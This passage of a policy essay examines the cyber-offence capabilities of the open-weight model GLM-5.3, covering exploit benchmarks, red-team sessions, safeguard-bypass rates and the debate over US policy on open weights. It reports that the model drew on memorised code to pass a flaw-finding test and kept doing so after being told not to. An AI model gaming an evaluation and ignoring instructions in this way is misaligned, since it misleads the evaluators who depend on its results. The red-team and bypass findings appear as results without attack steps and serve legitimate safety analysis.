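| ExploitBench: overall score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench: complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%; Kimi K3: 0% |
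| Attacks in several stages on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | Irregular's best result for an open-weight model |

Baptista and Chen pointed out in August that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's scores. Anthropic's figures come from Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

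The two ExploitBench rows are consistent because they compare GLM-5.3 with different models. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, but remained well behind Mythos 5, its newer and stronger successor.

Anthropic also had security researchers work with GLM-5.3 in isolated environments. In one session, the model worked for a day with less than an hour of human attention. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two publicly known flaws in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers were professionals, so the tests don't show how much a beginner could do.

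Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found a reason to distrust some of the scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can find the flaw by noticing what has changed, without understanding why the code is unsafe. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to.

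CyberGym and Chrome's engine also involve public code, so memorisation may have inflated those scores too. But Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. I think the previously unknown flaws in the browser are the best evidence that the capability is real, because memorisation can't explain them.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. This is a fair comparison of what attackers can get, but it is a little unfair as a judgement of Z.ai's workmanship, because the 100% figure came from a copy of GLM-5.3 with altered weights, and only Anthropic could make such a copy of Claude.

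Z.ai's hosted version of the model filters requests, checks the purpose of a task as the model works, and relies on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When Z.ai announced the model, the company itself said that only the training would still work as a protection after it published the weights, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, in *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*. The two-week delay was partly meant to strengthen the model's protections, but refusal training is easy to undo.

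Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power. That would stop someone with a laptop, but not an organised criminal group. The model has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each it would fit on two servers with eight H100s each. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, the price Hyperstack charged for Kimi K3's hardware, the two servers would cost $32 an hour.

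CAISI's assessment, published 12 days before Anthropic's, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months, which, if correct, would give defenders about two to three more months to prepare. Some of the American models were available only to vetted users, as Kumari notes, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

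All these tests measure what a model could do, and there is much less evidence of what attackers have done with one. The House committees cite public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source attack tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use such models, but not how much the model contributed or whether a different one would have done as well, which is what marginal risk would measure. The attacker could also have used DeepSeek through an API, without downloading anything.

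Defenders use GLM-5.3 as well. Z.ai said in September that 100 security companies had connected GLM models to their products and operations, and that cybersecurity was the first industry where the model had earned substantial revenue. Anthropic's researchers reported the browser flaws they had found to the browser's maintainer. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write a patch and everyone who runs the software has to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched computer.

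### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories ask American policymakers to fund computing power and shared datasets for researchers and startups, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models let more teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argue that openness helps people develop safeguards, because many researchers can examine a model and improve its protections. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

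Dario Amodei replied a few days later in a post for Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

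He rejected both claims about safety, saying that the opposite seemed at least as likely. His main example was that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly produce a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from startups and universities.

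Amodei's reply overstates the letter's claim. He disputes that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, while the letter says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But the letter offers little evidence even for this weaker claim.

The Hugging Face incident supports the letter's first claim, at least for a company that already has skilled security staff. GLM-5.3 shows the argument's limit, since attackers received the model on the same day as most defenders. Z.ai gave only selected partners early access, for about two weeks. If it had shared the model widely with defenders four months before release, they might have had a real advantage.

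The second claim is only partly true so far. Researchers use open weights to develop safeguards, including Microsoft's backdoor scanner and methods for preventing emergent misalignment, and developers of closed models can use many of those results too. But no safeguard has yet reliably protected an open model from people who have its weights and want to misuse it. Amodei himself describes AE Studio and Anthropic's work on removable modules as promising, though the researchers had tested the approach only on fairly small models.

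Amodei's own proposal for testing models would be hard to enforce. If a closed model fails a test after release, its developer can add a filter or withdraw it, but an open model has to pass before release. An American law wouldn't bind Z.ai or Moonshot when they publish in China. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global and need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since they threaten China too.

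The letter also warns against leaving an important technology to a few providers. If only a few companies have the most capable models, they and their governments decide who may use them and on what terms. This happened to customers outside the United States when they lost access to Fable 5. Open weights reduce this dependence but don't remove it. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Moonshot does, but still depends on Moonshot or a rival for a better model, and on someone else for chips. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would leave foreign users with copies that slowly become outdated. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the risks of publishing some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits, and that there are other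 ways to spread influence over AI.

Each side would also profit from the policies it supports. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Dell sells servers, and Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that benefit from cheap models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock market listing, so it would benefit if customers came to see its cheaper rivals as dangerous. OpenAI has a similar interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that models like GLM-5.3 would probably increase the threat from attackers. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from government institutes, and in this case CAISI's findings broadly matched Anthropic's.

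### US policy as of December 2026

The US government has not banned open-weight models or stopped American companies from using Chinese ones. In July, officials were considering procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and other ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also looked at adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which mainly restricts what people may export to a company. The article's claim that listing them would effectively block American access to their technology therefore seems too strong. Z.ai is already on the list, and Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model.

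American companies accuse several Chinese developers of large-scale, unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the US government had not listed any developer for distillation by mid-October. Amodei and the industry letter both support action against unlawful distillation, though the letter also defends the technique as a normal part of AI development.

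In August, the US government's safety review of new AI models did not cover open-weight ones, according to *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), on the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch. CAISI still tests important open models, and it doesn't need the developer's permission once the weights are public. By then, CAISI can use its findings to warn defenders but not to influence the decision to release.

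The strongest measure so far restricts remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been using to train models in data centres outside China. The administration issued the rules on 16 November (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026), and they took effect three days later. Some data-centre operators that already provide this access must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

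Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. Chips are one of the few such points, because training a large model requires so many of them. The new rule can slow the next Chinese models, but it does not affect GLM-5.3. Lin writes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November and may now come out in early 2027 or later. The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas computing power.

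Such delays would affect researchers too, since many now rely on Chinese models. The House committees concluded that no American open-weight model competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance. They recommended building an American alternative, tracking which models organisations use, and sharing more information about threats. Uren thinks building an American alternative is the best idea in the report, since companies will keep choosing Chinese models as long as they have no good domestic option.

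The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report that Hindustan Times carried in November. It wasn't clear then whether the idea had much support in the administration. The rule would reveal more of the hidden use, but only where companies know which model their products came from.
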